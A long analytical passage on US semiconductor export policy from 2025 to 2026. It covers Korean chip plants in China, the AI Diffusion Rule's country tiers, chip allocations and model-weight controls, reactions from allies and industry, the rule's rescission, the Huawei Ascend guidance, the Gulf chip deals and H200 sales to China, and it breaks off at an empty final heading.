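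The American argument was mainly about fairness to American companies. *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" and pointed out that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating but did not intend to license capacity expansions or technology upgrades.

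South Korea's industry ministry replied that it had stressed to the Commerce Department how much the global chip supply depended on the stable operation of these plants. It promised to keep negotiating to limit the harm to Korean companies. The ministry was right about the dependence, since the plants make a substantial part of the world's memory. Freezing their technology also carries a risk for American policy, because Chinese memory makers such as YMTC could take the customers the plants lose. On the other hand, a modern factory in China trains Chinese engineers and supports local suppliers, whoever owns it.

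The two sides settled on annual licenses. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 at the end of December 2025, according to Reuters' *US clears Samsung, SK Hynix chip tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). TSMC said its license lets all its suppliers ship controlled items to Nanjing without licenses of their own (quoted in Jin and Lee, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*, 2025). In daily operation this is close to VEU status. The main difference is that the companies must now reapply every year, which gives Washington a regular chance to change the terms.

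The US government did not need South Korea's agreement to withdraw VEU status, and South Korea had no legal means of restoring it. The US ban on upgrades has been less clear in practice. In August 2026, Wang (2026) found in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both Korean companies were raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reported that by October they were modernizing plants in China to make more advanced memory, and that Samsung said it was working closely with the US government. BIS may be treating some newer machines as replacements needed to keep a factory running.

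SK Hynix reached the limits of that flexibility in Dalian. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in New York and wanted to help pay for them by producing more in China. SK Hynix argued that installing machines in a cleanroom it had built in 2023 would not count as expansion. The Commerce Department would not approve the machines, though it had not formally refused them by early November, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). SK Hynix also needed the Treasury Department to waive its restrictions on American investment in China.

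Solidigm dropped the New York plan in December, partly because of the missing licenses. A weaker market for flash memory also contributed, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). By then the Trump administration was also threatening high tariffs on companies that did not manufacture in the United States. In *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, Lee (2026) cites an industry official who said that Washington wanted more chipmaking at home and less advanced chipmaking in China, and that this was squeezing Korean companies.

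## January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and its country tiers

Until January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, Chinese-owned companies and some forty other countries. On 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement to every country. The rule exempted the sales BIS considered least risky and set limits on most of the rest. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but they never had to because BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes.

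### A license for every destination

The worldwide license requirement applied to chips above the upper thresholds set in October 2023, such as the H100, and to computers containing them. Exporters still needed no license to ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as fast gaming cards, to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries.

For this requirement to cover foreign-made chips, BIS also had to extend the advanced computing FDPR, which did not yet apply to most of the world. It did not cover, for example, an AI chip that a foundry in Taiwan made for a Polish company's data center in Warsaw. BIS replaced the country groups in the rule's destination scope with "worldwide." An advanced chip made with the listed American technology or equipment then became subject to the EAR wherever its maker sold it.

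### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups, which analysts called tiers, and treated buyers differently depending on their country's tier. The first tier was the United States and 18 partners: ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland) and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway. The third was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. All other countries were in the second tier.

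To be in the first tier, a country needed government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States. BIS's second criterion is vague enough to fit almost any choice. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports. Six weeks earlier, BIS had exempted Poland, Greece and Switzerland from the chip-tool rule but not South Korea or Taiwan. Now it put South Korea and Taiwan in the first tier and left the other three out. South Korea and Taiwan make the chips and memory, which probably mattered more than their export laws.

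First-tier buyers could buy unlimited chips without a license, but only if the data center and the buyer's ultimate parent were both in first-tier countries. A Polish company's data center in Berlin did not qualify, because Poland was not in the first tier.

The rule did not limit the quantity of chips sold to the 18 partners, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that no restrictions applied to these sales. But before the first shipment, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the first tier without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such a customer for training the most advanced closed models. The seller had to send BIS this certificate if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A French cloud company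 would have needed American permission to sell a Polish company enough computing time in Marseille to train such a model, even though both were in the EU's single market.

### Rationing the second tier

A buyer in the second tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP of chips each calendar year without a license, or 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The limit applied to the buyer's whole corporate group, and the buyer certified its own running total. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor.

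All but small orders from second-tier countries needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the country had received 790 million TPP, about 49,900 H100s, from 2025 through 2027, and would deny applications after that. Every second-tier country had the same allocation, so India could import as much as Iceland. Small orders and chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the allocation. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licenses would generally last one year, which made it hard for a dealer to reserve part of a country's allocation before finding a customer.

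A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with US policy.

A separate BIS provision for supply chains allowed private companies to develop, produce or store the chips without a license and without using up any of the allocation, provided that the products went to customers outside the third tier.

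### Approved data center companies

The limits were looser for companies with VEU status, which BIS had opened to data centers in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule split this status into a universal and a national version.

Universal status was for companies headquartered in the first tier. One approval would let a company build data centers anywhere outside the third tier, within limits based on the total advanced computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. It could put no more than 25% of that total outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any single second-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 in the second tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

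National status was open to companies from any country outside the third tier, but each grant covered a single country. A company's limit in that country rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated how large a cluster of chips the biggest AI models would need and set the limits to trail that need by about 12 months. Several companies could hold national status in the same country, each with its own limit. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips bought under either kind of status did not count toward the country's allocation.

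The next table converts the fixed limits into H100s and into B300s, the newer Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 60,000.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Doubled country allocation | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| National status, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
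| National status, last quarter of 2025 | 1.5825 billion | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| National status, last quarter of 2026 | 4.273 billion | 269,900 | 71,200 |
| National status, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 | 84,400 |

### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and more easily remove its safeguards. The control covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computing operations. That many operations would take 50,000 H100s about two months at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

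Sending such weights to any country required a license, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to recipients headquartered outside the first tier. It reasoned that anyone who stole a copy of the weights could keep the model permanently and send it anywhere instantly. Companies headquartered in the first tier were exempt from the license requirement and could keep the weights anywhere outside the third tier, if the site met certain security standards.

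BIS wrote a matching FDPR for models trained abroad. It treated the data center as a plant and its advanced chips as major components, so weights produced with controlled chips became subject to the EAR. If a French company had trained a sufficiently large model in Paris on chips made in Taiwan, the chips would have been subject to American law because the foundry used American machines, and the model would have been subject to it because it was trained on those chips. To give the weights to a Polish customer, the company would have needed a license from Washington, which it probably would not have received. The model-weight FDPR therefore depended on the worldwide chip FDPR and covered a product with no physical connection to the American machines.

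The control left out a good deal:

- Published weights were exempt, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being.
- A closed model was exempt if it was less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it.
- A developer could train a published model further without coming under the control, up to 2×10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.
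- Customers abroad could use any model over the internet, because the rule controlled possession of the weights and not access to the model's answers.

BIS also warned American cloud companies about training AI models for foreign-owned customers. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company hired a cloud provider to train a controlled model in Virginia, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer would export the weights. A provider that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

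### Conditions on foreign data centers

A company that wanted VEU status had to accept nineteen paragraphs of conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. Some covered data center security. Each data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data, and a FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

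The company also had to end its reliance on advanced chips and specified networking equipment from Chinese and other third-tier suppliers. It had to follow US restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company. People who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could not enter the site unescorted, and those who had worked for any Chinese company needed extra vetting. The company had to give BIS a count of its advanced chips twice a year.

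For national status, a company also had to give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Under one paragraph of the rule, the status was conditional on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement. Another passage stated only that BIS might seek assurances first.

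Companies accepted these conditions in return for chips, much like the written assurances behind the early FDPR. The European Community had objected in 1982 to regulating foreign companies through such promises. The argument from market access is easier to make here, because a company that refused the terms would lose only the extra chips. But a cloud company that planned to compete in AI could hardly do without those chips.

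### A 100,000-chip data center in Poland

Suppose that in late 2025 someone had wanted to build a data center in Poland with 100,000 H100s, or 1.5832 billion TPP.

A Polish operator without VEU status could not have carried out the project unless Poland had first reached an agreement with Washington to double its allocation. Even then, the allocation would have been about 200 chips short. The operator could have bought the rest as a small order, but no other Polish company could then have gotten a license until 2028.

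National status would have been the practical route. At the end of 2025 it allowed 99,955 H100s, 45 fewer than the operator needed. The limit rose to about 120,000 on 1 January 2026, so the operator could have made up the shortfall then.

An American cloud company with universal status could have placed up to 7% of its computing power in Poland. To install 100,000 H100s there, it would have needed the equivalent of at least 1.43 million worldwide, with at least 1.07 million in first-tier countries, including at least 714,000 in the United States. A French company would have needed the same worldwide total, but none of it had to be in France or the United States. In 2025, perhaps a few American companies had that much computing power, and probably no French company did.

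A smaller American or French company could have applied for national status in Poland and had the same limit as the Polish operator. It is less clear what it could have obtained with an ordinary license. The regulation set a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in the first tier, but it also applied the country allocation to shipments to countries like Poland. BIS said in its published answers that chips licensed to any company without VEU status would count toward the host country's allocation.

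| | Polish operator, national status | American company, universal status | French company, universal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in Poland | 99,955 H100s at the end of 2025, rising to about 319,900 in 2027 | 7% of its computing power | 7% of its computing power |
| Rest of its fleet | Separate approval for each country | At least 75% in the first tier and 50% in the United States | At least 75% in the first tier |
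| Customer list for BIS | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Storing controlled closed weights at its own site | Not allowed | Allowed if secure | Allowed if secure |
| Training a controlled model in Poland | Only with BIS's permission | Only with BIS's permission | Only with BIS's permission |

For the Polish operator, the ban on storing weights might have mattered more than the number of chips. The operator could have owned a data center with 100,000 H100s and still been unable to run the best closed American models there, while an American competitor nearby could have run them. Its customers would have had to use those models through a data center run by a first-tier company.

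Newer chips would have changed the result, because a data center with 100,000 B300s has a TPP of 6 billion, above even the 2027 limit for national status. A limit expressed as a share avoids this problem, since a company that replaces its whole fleet with B300s can also put B300s in Poland. The rule set fixed limits for companies from the second tier and used shares mainly for American companies.

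### The case for the rule

BIS's first concern was diversion. The headquarters test already covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it relied on sellers to find out who owned their customers. A worldwide license requirement let BIS examine large buyers itself. The allocation also limited how many chips could be diverted if a buyer deceived both the seller and BIS.

The exemption for small orders weakened this argument. Ten shell companies with no visible connection could have bought almost 17,000 H100s a year between them, with each certifying only its own purchases. BIS would have received copies of the certificates, but only within 30 days of each shipment. Without some exemption for buyers such as universities and hospitals, BIS would have received too many applications to handle, so the question was whether a limit of 1,699 chips a year per company was too high.

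The second aim was to keep the training of the most advanced models in trusted countries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for such training in the United States and among close allies. BIS feared that advanced models could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It thought the risk of theft was greatest for the newest models. Delaying other countries' large clusters by a year would give the government time to study what each generation of models could do. BIS also recognized that American companies needed to build abroad to serve foreign customers, so it made room for them in the second tier.

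This is a better argument for the conditions on training than for the country allocations. A company with VEU status needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model in the second tier, however many chips it had there. The allocation mainly limited the total computing power a country could import. It did not by itself rule out training a controlled model, since 49,900 H100s could in principle reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about two months.

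The rule also gave Washington leverage over data center companies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (February 2025) explains that by restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions, BIS could make these companies accept its security and reporting requirements. The White House wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", and a company that had removed its Chinese equipment to qualify for an exemption would have been slow to put it back. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule as a way to compete with China and curb chip smuggling.

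### How tight the limits were

The most detailed early independent assessment is *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which Barath Harithas wrote in February 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the first tier. The limits for universal status therefore roughly matched the industry's existing distribution. They would have affected companies that differed from the average, such as Oracle, which was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS thought this investment would probably put Oracle over the 7% limit.

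Malaysia stood to lose the most. SemiAnalysis expected its data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that, about 1,700 megawatts, suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that half could run about 1.2 million of them, 24 times the country's allocation. Companies with VEU status could have used some of this space, but that would not have covered all of the builders' plans, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts.

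Some second-tier countries would have gained. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a license for every advanced chip since November 2023. Under the new rule, their companies could have placed small orders without one and would have known how many more chips to expect. Most other second-tier countries had not needed a license before and would have been worse off, though many of the poorer ones would probably never have reached the limit of 50,000 H100s by 2027.

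CSIS also argued that the allocation would shrink as chips improved. It calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, 13,200 GB300s, or only 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. This is a little misleading, because the smaller number of newer chips would give the country the same computing power, though the country would fall behind everyone whose computing power was growing.

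BIS tied the limit for a single company with national status to the growth of the largest training clusters, and set it to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The country allocation was fixed, so it would have gone from about 25% above one such company's limit to less than a sixth of it. Rhodium Group warned that the caps risked becoming obsolete. By 2027, a country whose companies had not obtained national status would have had little chance of building anything near the frontier.

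That may have been the intention, since the allocation was meant to push companies toward VEU status and its security conditions. But it also gave them a reason to look elsewhere. CSIS thought that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind. It worried more that a group of second-tier countries would gradually build a less advanced AI industry of their own to avoid depending on Washington. Farrell and Newman raised the same objection about chokepoints in general, but here it applied to countries that the United States was not trying to punish.

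CSIS saw a similar danger in the exemption for published weights. A developer in India or the Emirates could escape the control on its model by publishing the weights, which would strengthen open models, a field where Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were already prominent. The incentive to publish was probably weak at first, because it applied only to developers whose models had been trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and surpassed every published model. In early 2025, hardly any developer in the second tier was close to that.

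## January 2025 to mid-2026: objections to the tiers, rescission and what followed

The AI Diffusion Rule put more than a hundred countries in its second tier, including many whose governments considered themselves close American allies. Those governments began to object on the day BIS released the rule. American chip and cloud companies had already begun objecting on the basis of drafts.

### A divided single market

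The European Commission's heads of technology and trade policy protested at once. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that selling the EU chips without limits was in the United States' own economic and security interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market and harm to the three countries' AI industries.

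The EU was already building AI computing as a shared resource. According to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025), five of the nine supercomputers that the EU's joint program had commissioned were in second-tier countries. Greece and Luxembourg, also in the second tier, were due to host two of the EU's first "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to such machines. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, could not imagine why BIS would exempt Germany but not Luxembourg. The only retaliation he could see was restricting ASML's machines, which he thought might destroy the company.

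Defenders of the rule mostly answered that it would affect few countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) judged that it mainly affected the few with the ambition and means to build very large data centers. Polish figures support this. Poland had about 5,000 advanced AI chips, mostly in universities and research centers, and its allocation was about 50,000, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025) from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, also put Poland's use at less than 10% of the limit.

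That is a good answer about costs in 2025, but it does not explain why BIS put members of the same customs union in different tiers. A server that lands in Hamburg can go to Gdańsk by truck without passing a customs post, so BIS would have had to rely on the buyer's written promises. BIS could have argued that national authorities enforce the EU's common export rules unevenly, but it published no comparison of their enforcement.

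### NATO allies in the second tier

Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in the second tier. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that NATO allies, as well as EU members, were treated unequally. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that Washington had not informed Poland in advance and "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. In its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), the Polish computing society PTI objected on military grounds, citing Polish service in Afghanistan and Iraq, purchases of American weapons and the defense of NATO's eastern flank.

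BIS's criteria for sorting countries were safeguards against diversion and a useful AI industry. It had never promised to sort them by military loyalty, and sending troops to Iraq is little evidence that a country can prevent the diversion of chips. But the Polish government could not find out which criterion it had failed. Standerski said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason, according to a Reuters report carried by Froggyweb. A country can't work its way out of the second tier without knowing why it is there, which weakened the rule as an incentive to improve export controls.

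### National AI plans

Governments outside the EU complained more about losing control over their own AI plans. India's case was the most specific. In February 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to speed up construction of American AI infrastructure in India. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarizes a meeting that April of officials from both countries, companies and experts. An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed its allocation soon, because the limit would fall to roughly 17,000 next-generation chips. The executive's company had sales to lose, but participants more generally agreed that the rule needed changing. They considered its purpose sound but wanted BIS to take account of a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States.

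Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether Washington had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. According to Digitec, a Swiss retailer's news site, he said the limits would hurt ETH Zurich, a technical university whose research also benefits American companies. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported that by April his government had hired the lobbying firm Akin Gump to win full access to the chips.

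Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a waiver when he met Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, in February. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025) described the immediate damage to Israel as mostly reputational. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also thought the rule ignored their special relations with Washington, according to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*. The Saudis were planning a $5 billion AI data center project.

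Malaysia had more computing capacity at stake. Its science minister, Chang Li Kang, told The Star (2025), "Without AI chips, we will have problems." A deputy trade minister later told parliament that ordinary data centers for storage and online shopping would not be harmed, according to Bernama's *Malaysia’s AI Data Centre Development To Be Impacted By Recent US Restrictions* (2025).

The rule's defenders saw Malaysia as the best reason to have it. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. This argument is a serious one for Malaysia but has little bearing on Switzerland or India. Anthropic suggested letting countries like those move up a tier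 if their governments had strong data center security and technology controls. The Carnegie Endowment found much of the rule's reasoning sound but warned that other countries might see the rule as a coercive imposition of American values.

### Sales to Chinese rivals

American companies argued that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China. Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) predicted that the rule would cede markets to competitors and complained that BIS had rushed it out without meaningful input from industry. CCIA (2025) noted that five trade associations had raised similar concerns in a joint letter in December.

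Oracle, which planned large data centers in Malaysia, attacked the rule in the most detail. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) argued that most AI chips abroad ran ordinary business software and posed no danger, while any cluster big enough to train a frontier model used too much electricity to be hidden. He therefore wanted BIS to regulate only very large clusters. He also objected that thousands of commercial data centers would have to meet security standards written for US government data.

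Some of the companies' claims were exaggerated. Nvidia complained of controls on technology found in gaming PCs, but BIS had exempted gaming chips for buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80%. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than three quarters of AI data center capacity was in the first tier, where the rule set no limit on quantity.

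The Biden administration had spent much of the previous year considering whether China could fill the gap. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials found no evidence that China could export many AI chips in the near future. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling in American ones. The officials seem to have been right about 2025. But their argument would weaken over time, because American leverage would shrink as Chinese factories improved, and a data center built on Huawei chips would be hard to win back.

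### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its officials not to enforce the rule, and the department promised a replacement.

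Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the text stayed in the EAR, including the worldwide license requirement and the worldwide scope of the advanced computing FDPR. For example, a dealer that sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in Warsaw in June 2025 still needed a license under the text, but could expect no penalty for shipping without one. A later administration might have found it hard to punish a seller who had relied on the announcement, but the seller would still have shipped without a required license.

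A year later, GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined this arrangement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It noted that Commerce had published two versions of the release, one that "announced" a rescission and one that "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, but that Commerce was operating as if it had already repealed it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

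### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

The same day, BIS extended its claims in another area. It warned about the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models, told companies how to spot diversion, and issued guidance on China's own AI chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend series.

Under the reasoning in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), an AI chip that Huawei designs with American software and a Chinese foundry makes with American machines is probably the product of a violation unless someone obtained BIS's permission. The FDPR requires Huawei to have a license to send the design files to the foundry, and the foundry to have one to deliver the finished chips. Transactions involving a company under footnote 1 or 4 of the Entity List also require a license. BIS therefore thought it highly probable that such transactions needed its permission.

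General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, service or use a covered item if they know of an export violation connected with it, so it also applies to those who handle the chip later. BIS presumed that the prohibition applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and told anyone planning to use such a chip to ask the supplier for proof of authorization. BIS exempted only those who obtained a chip to test its capabilities. Because the EAR defines knowledge broadly, publishing the guidance also made it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance.

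The earlier foreign direct product rules had mostly kept goods from reaching Huawei, but by this reasoning a company in Brazil could break American law by running a Chinese chip bought from a Chinese seller.

In its first press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it replaced this with a line about alerting industry to the "risks" of using Chinese chips, though the release was still dated 13 May. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the updated release on 16 May. The new wording was more accurate, since BIS could only presume a violation without knowing how each chip was made. The change did not alter the law, and in its guidance BIS still threatened users in the United States and abroad with penalties.

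China called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and urged BIS to withdraw it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). About a week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Ascend servers. Her office retracted the statement the next day, possibly in part because of the guidance.

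### Why the rule fell

The change of president was the main reason for the rescission. Biden's officials had already heard companies' main objections when they issued the rule. A Democratic successor might have moved Poland or Switzerland into the top tier, but would probably not have abandoned the whole system four months after the rule was issued.

The rule could still have survived Trump's return to office, however. The Republican-led House committee on China had urged the Biden administration to go ahead with it, and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump security official, had publicly praised the approach. When Netanyahu asked for his waiver in February, a senior Trump official told Axios that "we can't start making exceptions right now" because national security was at stake. By the spring, officials were considering replacing the tiers with agreements with individual governments, according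 to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. In May, CTech reported that a Commerce spokeswoman had said officials considered the tiers "unenforceable".

Pressure from industry and the Gulf states probably explains the timing. Globes attributed the reversal to pressure from Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The announcement came on the day Trump arrived in Riyadh. Chip sales were on the agenda, and Nvidia's chief executive was among the business leaders there. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, since the 15 May compliance date would have forced a decision that week anyway.

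European protest seems to have contributed least to the rescission. Gawkowski had raised Poland's case with Vice President JD Vance in February, but no European country obtained a move to a better tier or a special agreement before BIS rescinded the tiers. BIS did cite the damage to diplomatic relations, as the Europeans had, but that complaint suited an administration that already wanted to criticize its predecessor.

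### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf had been subject to licensing since November 2023. G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted Nvidia chips, for example, negotiated for months, during which it sold its holdings in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration considered this a success, but the process was too slow to repeat for every country, which was one reason it wrote the Diffusion Rule.

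Trump returned to individual deals, on a much larger scale. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. Nvidia also agreed to supply Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

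The companies still needed licenses, which came slowly. BIS reportedly held back approvals for the UAE until the Emiratis had settled their matching investments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have applied for national VEU status, which would have allowed about 26,400 chips of that generation at the end of 2025. Its license was therefore only a third larger than the limit available under a rule that Trump's officials had called unworkable. The 100,000 chips a year foreseen for G42 in the preliminary agreement would have far exceeded any of the rule's limits. The conditions Biden's officials had set were mainly security measures and a break with Chinese suppliers, while Trump's officials also asked for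 investment in the United States.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In April 2025, when the Diffusion Rule had not yet taken effect, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Chinese companies had already ordered about 1.3 million of these chips, worth $16 billion, according to figures Anthropic cited. The government reversed itself in July and said it would grant licenses. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China.

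The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for license applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the money but had not published a regulation requiring it. It is also awkward for a security agency to take a share of sales that it had recently blocked as dangerous. There was little revenue to share, because Chinese authorities questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

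In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS put this into a regulation on 15 January 2026. Baker McKenzie explained that the agency would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Eligible for case-by-case review |
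|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which BIS had kept out of China since 2022, and faster memory.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. If a company ships the same chip to China directly from Taiwan, BIS still presumes that it will deny the license. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore first go to the United States. There, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must certify the capabilities of each shipment, though it can test a sample. A proclamation Trump signed at about the same time puts a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the country on their way to foreign customers.

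The government appears to use this detour to collect its quarter of the revenue without taxing an export. The detour also changes the role of the FDPR, which gives Washington authority over the direct route from Taiwan to China. By keeping that route closed, BIS can send the trade through American territory, where its legal power is much less open to dispute. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) treats the license conditions and the tariff together as a new strategy.

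The seller must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must name remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

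With the cap at half of American sales, China could receive 200,000 H200s if American customers had received 400,000. That is about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India for three years. BIS can still refuse any application, but the policy had moved far from Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead over China.

### What the May 2026 guidance settled

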